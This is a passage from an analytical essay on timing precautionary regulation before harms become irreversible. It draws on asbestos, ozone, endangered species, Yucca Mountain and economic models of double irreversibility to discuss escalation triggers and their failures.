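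In 2023 authorities in five European countries proposed restricting PFAS as a group, largely because these chemicals or their breakdown products are very persistent. Restricting the whole group also stops manufacturers from replacing a restricted substance with an untested close relative. Persistence seems a good reason to demand stronger evidence of safety and to limit releases into the environment early. It is a weaker reason for a complete ban when the use is valuable and the substance can be contained.

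### Escalating against a firm

Regulators also need a way to increase pressure on firms. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite arranged sanctions in a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion and moves up to warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and finally licence withdrawal. If the firm cooperates, the regulator moves back down. Most cases should end near the base, partly because firms know the regulator could go to the top.

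This approach saves money and preserves goodwill with firms that would comply anyway. But the pyramid ties the response to a firm's behaviour, and even a fully cooperative firm can sell a technology that is about to become irreversible. Persuading that firm to file better reports will not keep the correction window open.

Climbing one step at a time can also be too slow. A regulator that needs six months at each of six levels reaches the top after three years. In the soil additive example, the share also reaches 40 per cent after three years if it doubles every year. A regulator with less time needs to be able to skip levels. The pyramid is therefore a good guide to enforcing each restriction, but the state of the correction window should decide which restriction applies.

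### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below combines these ideas. No authority uses it, and its numbers are only examples. Its entry conditions come from the timing rule. T is a cautious estimate, with a 90 per cent chance that the true value is higher, and τ is the time needed to stop the technology and undo its effects.

| Level | Entry condition | Response | Exit condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
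| Monitor | A credible route to harm above a stated minimum | Firms report use, and the regulator publishes estimates of T and τ | Two successive reviews find no such route | Regulator's technical staff |
| Prepare | T is below 3τ | Firms fund and rehearse a removal plan | T is above 4τ at two successive readings | Regulator |
| Limit | T is below 2τ | The regulator caps total use, and trials continue under the cap | T is above 2.5τ at two successive readings | Regulator, after advice from an independent panel |
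| Pause | T is below 1.25τ | A moratorium stops all new use | T is above 1.5τ at two successive readings | Minister, with the legislature's approval needed after 12 months |

A technology also moves down to monitoring if new evidence puts the possible harm below the stated minimum. The exit values are higher than the entry values so that small changes in a reading don't switch a restriction on and off. Officials calculate T as if the restriction had been lifted. Otherwise there would appear to be plenty of time during a successful moratorium, so the regulator would end it and the problem would return.

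If the soil additive doubles every year from 5 per cent, T is 36 months and τ is 24, so T is 1.5τ and the cap applies. Without a cap, the moratorium would begin once T fell to 30 months, when 7 per cent of farms used the additive. This leaves a six-month margin before the share reaches the 10 per cent given by the timing rule. If the share doubled every six months, T would be 18 months, and the regulator would go straight to a moratorium.

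The other approaches adjust where the response starts and how it is enforced. A widespread and highly persistent substance, one of Klinke and Renn's Pandora risks, would start at the preparation level even if T looked long. A firm that hid data would face the sanctions in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, and the regulator would use the least favourable plausible estimate until the firm supplied the data.

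The power to decide moves from staff to elected politicians as restrictions become more expensive. This handover takes time, which τ must include. Stirling argues that precaution should apply equally to every option, including doing nothing. A minister considering a moratorium would therefore have to publish the expected harms of imposing it alongside those of allowing sales to continue.

Because the entry conditions are ratios, the ladder also needs a rule that the time between readings be shorter than the spare time, T minus τ. If T is ten weeks and τ is four, only preparation is due, but a regulator who takes readings every three months could miss the whole window.

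### When the triggers themselves fail

If the regulator announces that it will cap the soil additive at 10 per cent, suppliers have a reason to sell as much as they can before it does, and a stronger one if they know that nobody can reverse the change beyond 40 per cent. If this rush cut the doubling time from twelve months to six, the correct trigger would fall to 2.5 per cent. The regulator could reduce the incentive by counting signed contracts as use, or by making suppliers pay to remove anything they sold above the cap.

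Firms can also relabel a product or report its use selectively. Several indicators from independent sources are harder to manipulate than one. *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts* suggests that combining signals may make them more useful for decisions. The Dutch monitoring system, for example, includes projected sea-level rise, the amount of sand needed on beaches and the frequency of barrier closures.

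How officials combine warning signals strongly affects how often they respond to false alarms. Suppose four independent indicators each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real danger. If any one of them can trigger the response, the chance of a false alarm is 19 per cent. Requiring at least two lowers it to 1.4 per cent, and officials still detect 97 per cent of real dangers. These figures would be worse if one error could affect several indicators, for instance because they all used the same sales data.

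Indicators can miss the change that matters even when no one manipulates them. The dates for replacing the Thames Barrier were based on climate projections, but in 2026 officials were concerned that the gates were wearing out. The plan includes monitoring the condition of the defences and the reliability of the barriers, but this was not enough to bring the official date forward. Natural variation can also hide a trend. The 2021 review found that 93 per cent of the river flows it analysed had increased over 30 years, but the Agency could not tell whether the change would last.

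Some policy goals are too vague to define a trigger for. *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* reports that adaptation pathways work best when a gradual trend forces a clear decision, such as replacing a flood barrier. Dutch planners tried to define when the next measures for freshwater supply should begin, but put the work on hold because they lacked precise policy goals. Nobody can calculate when a policy will fail without agreeing what it is supposed to achieve. A regulator in this position can still schedule full reviews that take place regardless of the indicators. The Thames plan does this, and also allows for an earlier review if conditions change quickly.

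The hardest objection to answer is that officials may see the trigger go off and do nothing. Past warnings give some reason to expect this, and setting a number in advance doesn't force anyone to act on it. A legislature could make the response automatic unless a minister suspends it, gives reasons in public and sets a date for the suspension to end. Stopping the response would then require a formal decision. The minister could still use some judgement, which is necessary because a trigger can be wrong.

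Officials could also avoid acting by moving the trigger. The Environment Agency was right to change its dates when it learned more, and a rule against revision would have left London with the wrong ones. But an authority might revise a trigger because it is about to be reached. The old trigger could therefore remain in force until the evidence for a new one is published in a scheduled review. Loosening a trigger could also require approval from a body that would not have to pay for the response.

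Even when a trigger works as intended, officials can lack the money and authority to respond. The Agency maintains only 12 per cent of the more than 3,000 fixed defences along the Thames, and other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. A new barrier would cost at least 20 billion pounds, and setting a date for it does not give the Agency that money. This is why the ladder puts a funded and rehearsed removal plan before any restriction on use. Officials are more likely to act on a trigger if they already have the money, staff and legal power to respond.

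## What happened when early warnings met changes that were hard to undo?

People have often had a warning, and sometimes good measurements, years before they lost the chance to correct a harmful change. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects fourteen such cases. The table below shows two of them, along with the cases of two endangered Australian animals and an American nuclear waste site.

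| Case | First credible warning | First effective action | What people could still undo by then | Was there a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | Dust limits from 1969, ban in 1999 | Future exposure, but not the harm to people who had already breathed in the fibres | No |
| CFCs and the ozone layer | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | The thinning of the ozone layer, over about 80 years, but not the skin cancers it causes | No, but scientists reassess the problem every four years |
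| Christmas Island pipistrelle, a bat | 1998 | None in time | Nothing | Yes, but it only changed the bat's legal status |
| Orange-bellied parrot | 1917, confirmed by a survey in 1981 | Captive breeding from 1986, expanded in 2010 | The threat of extinction, by keeping a captive flock | In part: the recovery plan named actions to follow from monitoring |
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | 1987 | 2010 | The choice of site, since it held no waste, but not the lost years | No |

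### Asbestos

Companies began mining asbestos in Canada in 1879 and within 20 years were using it in more than a hundred products. Gee and Greenberg date the first warning to 1898 in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the agency's report. That year the British factory inspector Lucy Deane described the sharp, glass-like dust and how it injured workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor saw a man of 33 who said he was the last survivor of the ten people in his workroom. The doctor told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories now took more care over dust. Nobody checked the other nine deaths, and the inquiry left asbestos-related disease off its list of industrial diseases.

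Government inspectors first studied the health of asbestos workers at the end of the 1920s. Among 363 workers, they found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 per cent of those with at least 20 years in the trade and in none with less than four. Britain responded in 1931 with the world's first rules on asbestos dust. But officials had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968, and the rules didn't cover the insulation workers and builders who used asbestos outside the factories and often breathed in more of it. The table therefore doesn't count the rules as effective.

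Stopping exposure to asbestos does little for people who have already breathed in the fibres. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, appears on average about 40 years after first exposure, and a few months of exposure can be enough to cause it. If 1,000 people a year breathe in a fatal amount and each falls ill 40 years later, 40,000 people will have breathed in a fatal amount by the time the first cases appear, and a ban imposed then would save none of them.

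The delay also weakens the evidence. By the time doctors can measure the effect of one decade's dust, factories have usually reduced dust levels, so their owners can say conditions are now safe. Nobody can show otherwise for another 20 to 40 years, which Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". A trigger based on illness would therefore have come decades late. Dust readings would have given a much earlier signal, but officials would still have had to choose the right limit. The limit Britain introduced in 1969 took no account of cancer, and the epidemiologist Julian Peto later told an inquiry that one worker in ten would develop asbestosis at that level.

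Even so, a late ban could have prevented most of the harm. A study for Greenpeace compared the Dutch ban of 1993 with a hypothetical one in 1965, almost seventy years after Deane's report and soon after most experts had accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma. The earlier ban would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030 (65 per cent) and saved 41 billion of the 67 billion guilders in costs.

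The asbestos that builders had already installed is a separate problem. *From a 'magic mineral' to the stuff of nightmares* (Klebe, 2024) reports contaminated mulch at hundreds of sites in Sydney and elsewhere in New South Wales, including schools and hospitals, two decades after Australia banned asbestos.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) can stay in the atmosphere for decades, which makes them the kind of persistent chemical that Cousins and colleagues would restrict early. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear warning about them to 1974. Several countries banned most CFC spray cans within a few years, but worldwide controls took longer. Scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025, *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*), and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later.

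The first controls were modest. Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. In 2016 governments added the Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol without a numerical trigger. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment every four years, which gives governments a regular occasion to reconsider the controls. This approach seems to have worked partly because the first step was small enough to accept while the science was still developing, and because new substitutes made later steps cheaper. The same procedure would be riskier for a technology whose correction window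 was shorter than four years.

WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 assessment, which found that if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Industrial countries needed about a decade to phase out the main CFCs, but the Antarctic ozone layer will need almost eight decades to recover. Ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic peaked only around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared.

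The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). At its worst, the ozone deficit was 36.7 million tons, 27 per cent below the 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million. One mild year is weak evidence of recovery compared with the long decline in ozone-depleting substances, because weather also affects the hole and ozone was unusually low from 2020 to 2022.

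Governments still need measurements after they have acted. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. With fewer measurements, scientists would take longer to notice another violation, which would lengthen τ.

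### A bat and a parrot

The Christmas Island pipistrelle weighed 3.5 grams and lived on a single Australian island in the Indian Ocean. It was still common in 1984, but surveys in 1994 and 1998 showed a marked decline, and biologists monitored it intensively from 2004. Martin, Nally and colleagues (2012), in *Acting fast helps avoid extinction*, reconstruct what followed:

- In 2006, after numbers had fallen by more than 80 per cent since 1994, scientists urged the environment minister to capture the remaining bats for breeding. The government reclassified the species as critically endangered.
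- In January 2009 perhaps 20 bats remained, and researchers predicted extinction by June without an immediate rescue. The minister recommended practising on a similar species first, and in February set up an expert group.
- On 28 June the group recommended capturing the bats "as soon as practicable", and on 1 July the government agreed.
- In August searchers detected one bat and could not catch it. They recorded its last call on 26 August.

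The researchers' forecast implied that T was about five months in January 2009, and the decision alone took longer. The earlier trend would have falsely reassured officials. If numbers fall by 80 per cent in eleven years, they halve about every 4.7 years, so 20 bats in January would have become 18 by August. The estimate of 20 was rough, but the population clearly collapsed much faster than the trend, and a few deaths can close the correction window when a population is very small.

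The bat's recovery plan included a trigger for action, although the usual summary of this case is that scientists measured the decline but had no trigger. *Counting the books while the library burns* (Lindenmayer, Piggott and Wintle, 2013) examined 122 Australian recovery plans for threatened animals and found that only five, including the bat's, had triggers. The bat's trigger was confirmation of a substantial decline, and the resulting action was the change in its legal status in 2006.

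The trigger worked and the species' legal status changed, but that change could not save any bats. The *National Recovery Plan for the Christmas Island Pipistrelle Pipistrellus murrayi* (Schulz and Lumsden, 2004) carried a notice that the parties had not necessarily committed to specific actions and that funding depended on their budgets. A funded and rehearsed response is meant to prevent this weakness.

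The orange-bellied parrot was in similar danger, but it had a recovery team that included scientists and government officials, and a captive flock dating from 1986. In March 2010 the team concluded that the wild population would die out within three to five years. It decided to enlarge the captive flock and began to act within a day. It had a written plan within three weeks and brought in 21 more young birds during the next breeding season. τ was short in this case because the team already knew how to breed the birds and did not have to wait for a distant department to decide.

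The captive flock kept the species alive but did not secure the parrot's future in the wild. Between 1994 and 2006, the team released 264 captive-bred birds at a former breeding site without establishing a lasting population there. Martin and colleagues also acknowledge limits to comparing the parrot with the bat. The parrot is colourful and popular, which may have helped it attract support, and the bat might have died out even after a prompt rescue.

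Lindenmayer and colleagues found 34 cases in which people monitored a species until it disappeared locally, regionally or worldwide. In Booderee National Park in southern Australia, the greater glider, a tree-dwelling marsupial, was common in 2003 and gone by 2007. Biologists surveyed it once a year, and the researchers think three or four surveys a year would have confirmed the decline sooner. The loss may be reversible, since gliders live elsewhere. A trial reintroduction would have cost about 160,000 US dollars, but it did not go ahead because of budget constraints and other priorities.

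### A nuclear waste site in Nevada

Legislators can create lock-in before anything is built. Bergen identifies policy mistakes of this kind in the American search for a place to bury nuclear waste. In 1982 Congress told the Department of Energy to compare several sites, and the department committed to start collecting waste from power companies by 1998. In 1987, before the comparison was complete, Congress restricted the work to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, over the state's objections.

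In 2010 the federal government tried to withdraw the licence application. Nobody had buried any waste there, so every package was still at the level on the NEA's retrievability scale where retrieval is easiest. But the law named no other site, and the department had stopped investigating alternatives more than twenty years earlier. Taxpayers have since paid power companies billions of dollars because the government missed the 1998 deadline.

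Two choices caused most of the harm. Congress saved money by studying only one site, but gave up the alternatives that would have made it easier to change course. The deadline then pressured officials to proceed, and no comparable date required them to stop and reconsider. The French law on Cigéo avoids part of this problem by requiring reviews every five years, although France has also chosen a single site.

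### Technologies that people abandoned or changed

Some technologies are easier to give up than people expect. Many American oil refineries used mineral wool instead of asbestos in the 1940s and 1950s, yet in 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* opposed a complete ban on asbestos, calling it "valuable and often irreplaceable". By the 1970s, substitutes existed for most uses. Asbestos imports into the European Union fell from more than 800,000 tonnes a year in 1980 to 100,000 in 1993, several years before the EU ban. Gee and Greenberg attribute the slow spread of substitutes partly to industry cartels and partly to the low price of asbestos, which did not include the cost of the harm it caused.

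American nuclear power had the warning signs that Collingridge looked for, such as large units and heavy capital costs. In September 1974 power companies had 191 nuclear plants under construction, under review, on order or announced. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 of these and cancelled nine, according to Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms* in the European Environment Agency's second volume of case studies (2013). They ordered only 11 more between 1975 and 1978.

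Public opposition contributed to the decline, but inflation, expensive borrowing and weak demand for electricity mattered more. High capital costs make a finished reactor expensive to abandon, but they also made unfinished and unbuilt reactors obvious candidates for cancellation when money ran short. Collingridge's signs may therefore indicate lock-in more reliably after a reactor is built than before.

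People can also correct a technology without abandoning it. Nitrites protect cured meat from botulism, but in the 1970s scientists found that nitrites could form carcinogens called nitrosamines in the body. American officials kept nitrites legal but in 1978 required producers to use less and add a compound that blocks the reaction. Within a year of a monitoring programme starting, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of nitrosamines.

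These examples are too few to say how often people wrongly call a change irreversible. They suggest that a claim of lock-in needs the same scrutiny as a claim of harm, especially when the lock-in claim comes from an industry with a product to sell. In each case, though, people showed only that they could stop or alter the technology. None of them restored the environment to an earlier state.

### How often were the alarms false?

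Critics of precaution often cite a different set of cases, in which officials acted against dangers that did not exist. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged examples from books, articles, websites and interviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose it. Their list gives these totals:

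| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The science was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm, but nobody regulated | 11 | The claimed link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

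Two of the four false alarms led to restrictions on a product. The United States required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now think the mechanism does not apply to people. American officials approved irradiated bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968 after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. A World Health Organization review found irradiated food safe in 1981, and American officials approved irradiated spices in 1983, but many shoppers still avoided irradiated food.

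The other two were campaigns against natural threats. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as the year before. In 1976 President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu after twelve soldiers fell ill and one of them died. The expected epidemic never came, and about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a link to Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease.

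One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. This would have been much easier to reverse than injecting 40 million people. But during the 1957 epidemic, only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the massive outbreaks began. Officials feared, in effect, that getting stockpiled vaccine to people would take longer than the time available. Storing the doses at local clinics could have reduced that risk, although it would have cost more than central storage.

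Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) sharply criticizes the original version of their analysis, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox objects that they classified many highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated actual or potential harm. According to Cox, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes.

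The criticism seems justified for at least some entries. The list of real risks includes, for example, monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American regulators consider generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published their criteria so that others could try.

The 32 unsettled cases affect the share of false alarms even more than these disputed entries do. Counting only the real risks, the unsettled cases and the false alarms leaves 64 cases, of which 4, or 6 per cent, were false alarms. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless and officials had regulated every one, the share would be 36 in 64, or 56 per cent. Neither figure is the rate of false alarms among precautionary rules in general, because the sample came from lists of alleged mistakes.

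False alarms are also harder to discover than missed hazards. A missed hazard eventually harms people, whereas a ban on a harmless product may leave no sign that it was unnecessary, particularly if people could have learned this only by using the product. American officials took fifteen years to resume approving irradiated food, although Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly. Their strongest argument is the narrower one that critics offered few clear examples of needless regulation, despite having every reason to publicise them.

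### Cases chosen because they went wrong

The disasters in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* have the opposite bias. According to the introduction to the second volume (2013), the first looked at a selection of hazards and asked whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm. Hansen and Tickner describe every case in the first volume as a missed alarm. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

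Selecting cases this way makes ignored warnings look more reliable than they were. Suppose 20 chemicals caused disasters, each after an early warning, and 200 others attracted equally credible warnings but proved harmless. A historian who studied only the disasters would find that every warning was right, but an official who received a new warning would face a 20 in 220 chance of disaster, or 9 per cent. Under the rule that compares F with M, acting on it would be worthwhile only if a missed alarm did more than ten times as much harm as a false one. That may well be true of an irreversible harm, but the official could not calculate the 9 per cent without also counting the chemicals that proved harmless.

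Such cases are better evidence about how responses fail. The pipistrelle case alone disproves the claim that a trigger guarantees a rescue. A detailed history can also show which part of τ was too long. Britain lost three decades before it studied asbestos workers properly, and almost four more by failing to enforce its rules. Scientists had detected the bat's decline and recommended a rescue by 2006, but the government used up the remaining time deciding.

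To learn how often responses fail, researchers need samples that include successes. Lindenmayer and colleagues' survey of 122 recovery plans comes closer to such a sample, because they did not select plans by whether the species survived. They found that triggers were rare in the plans, but they did not test whether species with triggers do better.

*How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* (2021) estimated that conservation work had prevented 21 to 32 bird extinctions and 7 to 16 mammal extinctions since 1993. Over the same period, 10 bird and 5 mammal species died out or probably did. By this estimate, conservation work saved roughly 65 to 76 per cent of the species that would otherwise have disappeared. The figures depend on experts' judgements about what would have happened without that work, and many of the surviving species remain in danger.

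## What if the intervention is itself hard to undo?

The case for acting early on the pipe lining depended on the companies being able to resume spraying if the lining proved harmless, whereas nobody could clean the groundwater. Critics of precaution reply that many interventions are also hard to undo. American officials, for example, took fifteen years to start approving irradiated food again.

Restrictions make people spend money they cannot recover. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives the example of coal-burning power stations, which may have to install scrubbers to clean their smoke. If scientists later find that the pollution did little harm, the owners can't get their money back. Restrictions also create groups that benefit from keeping them in place. A ban on the lining would bring work to firms that lay new pipes, and those firms would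 have good reason to defend the ban.

The benefits people forgo during a delay are also lost for good. If a new drug would save 2,000 lives a year and officials spend an extra eighteen months on tests, 3,000 people die whom the drug would have saved. Delay can also destroy the option the regulator meant to preserve. While researchers study a lining for old iron pipes, the pipes keep rusting, and after a few years some may be too thin to line.

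If the losses from an intervention are as permanent as the damage from the technology, a rule that counts only the technology's irreversible harm will restrict too much.

### Two irreversibilities

Economists have studied this conflict mainly in connection with climate change. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, considered a society that is still learning how much harm a pollutant does. It may want to emit less now because it cannot undo the emissions later, or to invest less in pollution control because it cannot recover the investment. According to Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, Kolstad's model does not establish in general which motive is stronger. The result depends on how quickly the pollutant decays and the pollution-control equipment wears out, among other things.

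*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) works through a numerical case in which an industry emits 300,000 tonnes of a pollutant a year and 2 per cent of the accumulated stock decays each year. A policy that permanently ended these emissions would cost 2 billion dollars, none of it recoverable. Each tonne in the environment now does 20 dollars of damage a year. In ten years, people will learn whether the annual damage per tonne from then on will be 10 or 30 dollars, which are equally likely.

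The value of ending the emissions is

Eθ / [r(r + δ)],

where E is annual emissions, θ is the yearly damage per tonne, r is the interest rate (4 per cent) and δ is the decay rate. On average this is 2.5 billion dollars, so acting now brings a net gain of 500 million. A conventional cost-benefit analysis would recommend it.

A government that waits can drop the policy if the damage turns out to be low. If the damage is high, ending the emissions will be worth 3.75 billion dollars, for a net gain of 1.75 billion. The government has an even chance of that gain, and discounting over ten years reduces its present value by about a third. Waiting is therefore worth 587 million dollars, 87 million more than acting now, even though the pollution continues for another ten years.

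Small changes to the case reverse the result. All values are in millions of dollars, compared with never adopting the policy:

| Case | Act now | Wait ten years, then act only if damage is high |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 500 | 587 |
| The pollutant decays at 1 per cent a year instead of 2 | 1,000 | 838 |
| The government can recover 90 per cent of the cost after ten years | 684 | 587 |

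The case for acting now is stronger when the damage would last longer, as the earlier sections suggest. It is also stronger when the government can undo the policy, even if the damage is no more permanent.

But partial reversibility may be worth nothing. With the original figures, a government that could recover less than 62.5 per cent of the cost would keep the policy even if the damage turned out to be low, because the remaining benefits would exceed the refund. Acting now becomes the better choice only when the government can recover about 75 per cent of the cost.

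Greater uncertainty can also strengthen the case for waiting, so officials who find they know less than they thought may have reason to act later rather than sooner. If the damage might turn out to be 0 or 40 dollars a tonne instead of 10 or 30, the average is unchanged, and acting now is still worth 500 million if the cost is unrecoverable. But waiting is now worth about 1 billion, because the government avoids a larger mistake if the damage turns out to be 0.

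Pindyck also models a pollutant that never decays and whose costs keep changing unpredictably. Under the main assumptions, the government should wait until the expected benefits are more than twice the cost. Pommeret and Prieur object that permanent damage creates no option value in this kind of model, so only the policy's irreversibility is a reason to change the timing. In their own model, society cannot remove pollution it has already emitted, and that limit does affect its decisions. With their calibrated figures, the best level of pollution is lower than it would be without irreversibility.

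*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1999) also finds that the build-up of greenhouse gases matters more than unrecoverable investment in controlling them. Its model includes a risk of catastrophe that can grow with the stock of gases. But the model doesn't let people act on new information, so it doesn't test the main reason for waiting.

These models' results differ too much to support a general presumption for or against early action. They do show that a regulator needs to estimate how long the damage would last, how much of the policy's cost people could recover, and how much the government would learn by waiting.

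### Why regulators take small steps

Consultations, lawsuits and lobbying make it costly to change a policy. *Policy Persistence in Environmental Regulation* (Zhao, 2000) shows that a regulator who expects these costs will often make a smaller change now, or none. Policy may therefore change slowly partly because regulators are sensibly cautious about changes that are hard to reverse, as well as because of political pressure.

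Suppose a regulator can tighten an emissions limit later but never loosen it. Next year scientists will report that the ideal limit is either 40 or 80 tonnes, with equal odds. The loss from a wrong limit is the square of its distance from the ideal, and both years count equally. If the regulator could move freely, the best limit for this year would be 60. If it cannot loosen the limit, it should choose the value e that minimises

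(e − 60)² + ½(80 − e)²,

leaving out a constant that doesn't affect the choice. The answer is about 67. If the ideal might be 20 or 100 tonnes instead, the same calculation gives 73. Greater uncertainty therefore keeps the regulator closer to an old limit of 100.

If the old limit was 70, the regulator may do best to keep it. Suppose the regulator can still move the limit in either direction next year, but only if it makes no change now. Keeping the limit at 70 then gives a loss of 100 on this measure, while tightening it to 67 gives 133. The regulator keeps a limit that it knows is probably too loose, because changing it now would commit the regulator to one direction.

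Zhao's results come from a model, and they change if loosening costs as much as tightening. In that case, uncertainty can make the regulator more willing to move in one direction and less willing to move in the other. Still, the model provides a possible reason why officials might ignore a trigger on the escalation ladder, which is that they will want stronger evidence before imposing a cap they think will be permanent.

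People who expect an intervention to last may be right. In American states, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed in referendums since 1900 were in force a century later, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed. Because the votes were so close, the two groups of policies should have been similar, so the result of the vote itself probably caused much of the gap. The most likely explanation is that people stop paying attention once a vote is over. There is little sign that the policies created their own support, which counts against the theory that policies last mainly because new interests form around them. Technical regulations might be different, since the firms they affect have more reason to keep paying attention.

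### Precaution against every risk

Sunstein makes a more basic objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. A strong version of the principle requires regulation whenever an activity might harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this version "leads in no direction at all", because regulating and doing nothing both create risks.

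Some of these risks arise because people lose benefits. Strict testing protects patients from dangerous drugs but also delays their access to effective ones, and limits on genetically modified crops may deprive poor countries of cheaper and healthier food. Others come from substitutes. A country that closes its nuclear plants may burn more coal, and manufacturers that stop using asbestos may switch to other materials that cause cancer.

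In 2001 American officials were considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water. It would cost more than $200 million a year and might save anywhere from five to more than a hundred lives annually. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the expense could force some small water companies to close. Their customers would then dig private wells, where the water might contain more arsenic.

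Sunstein thinks people overlook such trade-offs partly because they feel losses from a new hazard more keenly than benefits they never receive. Many also assume nature is safe until someone interferes with it.

This argument defeats any rule that forbids every possible harm, but it does not show that the risks of intervening and of not intervening are equal. Asbestos substitutes may be dangerous, but they would have had to be extremely dangerous to outweigh the benefit of an earlier Dutch ban, which would have spared 34,000 victims. Sunstein does not object to weaker versions of the principle, such as Principle 15, and suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence a restriction. This is close to an escalation ladder, except that each step depends on the evidence of harm instead of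 the time left to correct it.

### Medical implants and the fear of lawsuits

The clearest evidence that legal risk can suppress useful technology comes from American medical implants. In the late 1980s many patients had serious problems with artificial jaw joints. Vitek, the leading manufacturer, went bankrupt in 1990, and its patients sued DuPont, the much richer company that had supplied the polymer. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed a similar course. Suppliers who earned little from implants decided the market wasn't worth the risk and began to withdraw.

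Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had caused the liability problems, to measure the effect on other implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the other devices. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which could buy materials elsewhere, so a general fall in demand for implants is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

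In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting recovered gradually, four to five years after the law, so the change took roughly 12 to 13 years to reverse, including the eight that lawmakers took to correct it. Patenting did not later rise above its usual level, which suggests that many of the missing inventions were abandoned rather than postponed.

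Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices may have cost society at least 4.1 billion dollars a year. They don't subtract the benefit of fewer faulty implants, so this is not the net harm. Patents are also an imperfect measure of what patients lost.

The result also may not apply to regulation in general. Two earlier large-sample studies found that higher liability was associated, on average, with more research or patenting, partly because it gave firms a reason to invent safer products. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* examined lawsuits over medical devices and found no slowdown in firms' patenting and some evidence that the lawsuits led to safer designs. The implant makers were unusually vulnerable because they depended on suppliers that could leave at little cost. A regulator planning a restriction should therefore check whether it might drive away a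 supplier that the whole industry needs.

### Restrictions that are easy to lift

The most direct reply to the objection is to judge interventions by the same standards as technologies. For the pipe lining, the comparison might look like this, with invented figures:

| | One-year pause, with the factory kept on standby | Permanent ban | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reversing it | 1 million dollars to restart production | 30 million for a new factory and crews | 12 million to strip the pipes, rising by 3 million a year |
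| Time | Two months | Three years | Five years |
| Completeness | Full, except for the water that leaked in the meantime | Partial, if the maker's engineers have left | None for the groundwater once it passes the limit |
| Who can act | The regulator | Any firm willing to invest | The water companies, while they have the crews |

The pause is much easier to reverse than either alternative, but the city loses a year's savings and someone must pay to keep the factory ready. That payment may be worthwhile if it turns a restriction that would destroy the supplier into one that officials can lift within two months. In Pindyck's terms, the payment raises the share of the cost that people can recover.

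Reversible restrictions are not always strong enough. A pause on new lining does nothing about the lining already in the ground, and if the correction window is about to close, the regulator may have to order that lining removed. The regulator should therefore choose the most reversible intervention that would work in time. This is another reason to act while the window is still long, since the cheaper and more reversible measures are the first to become inadequate.

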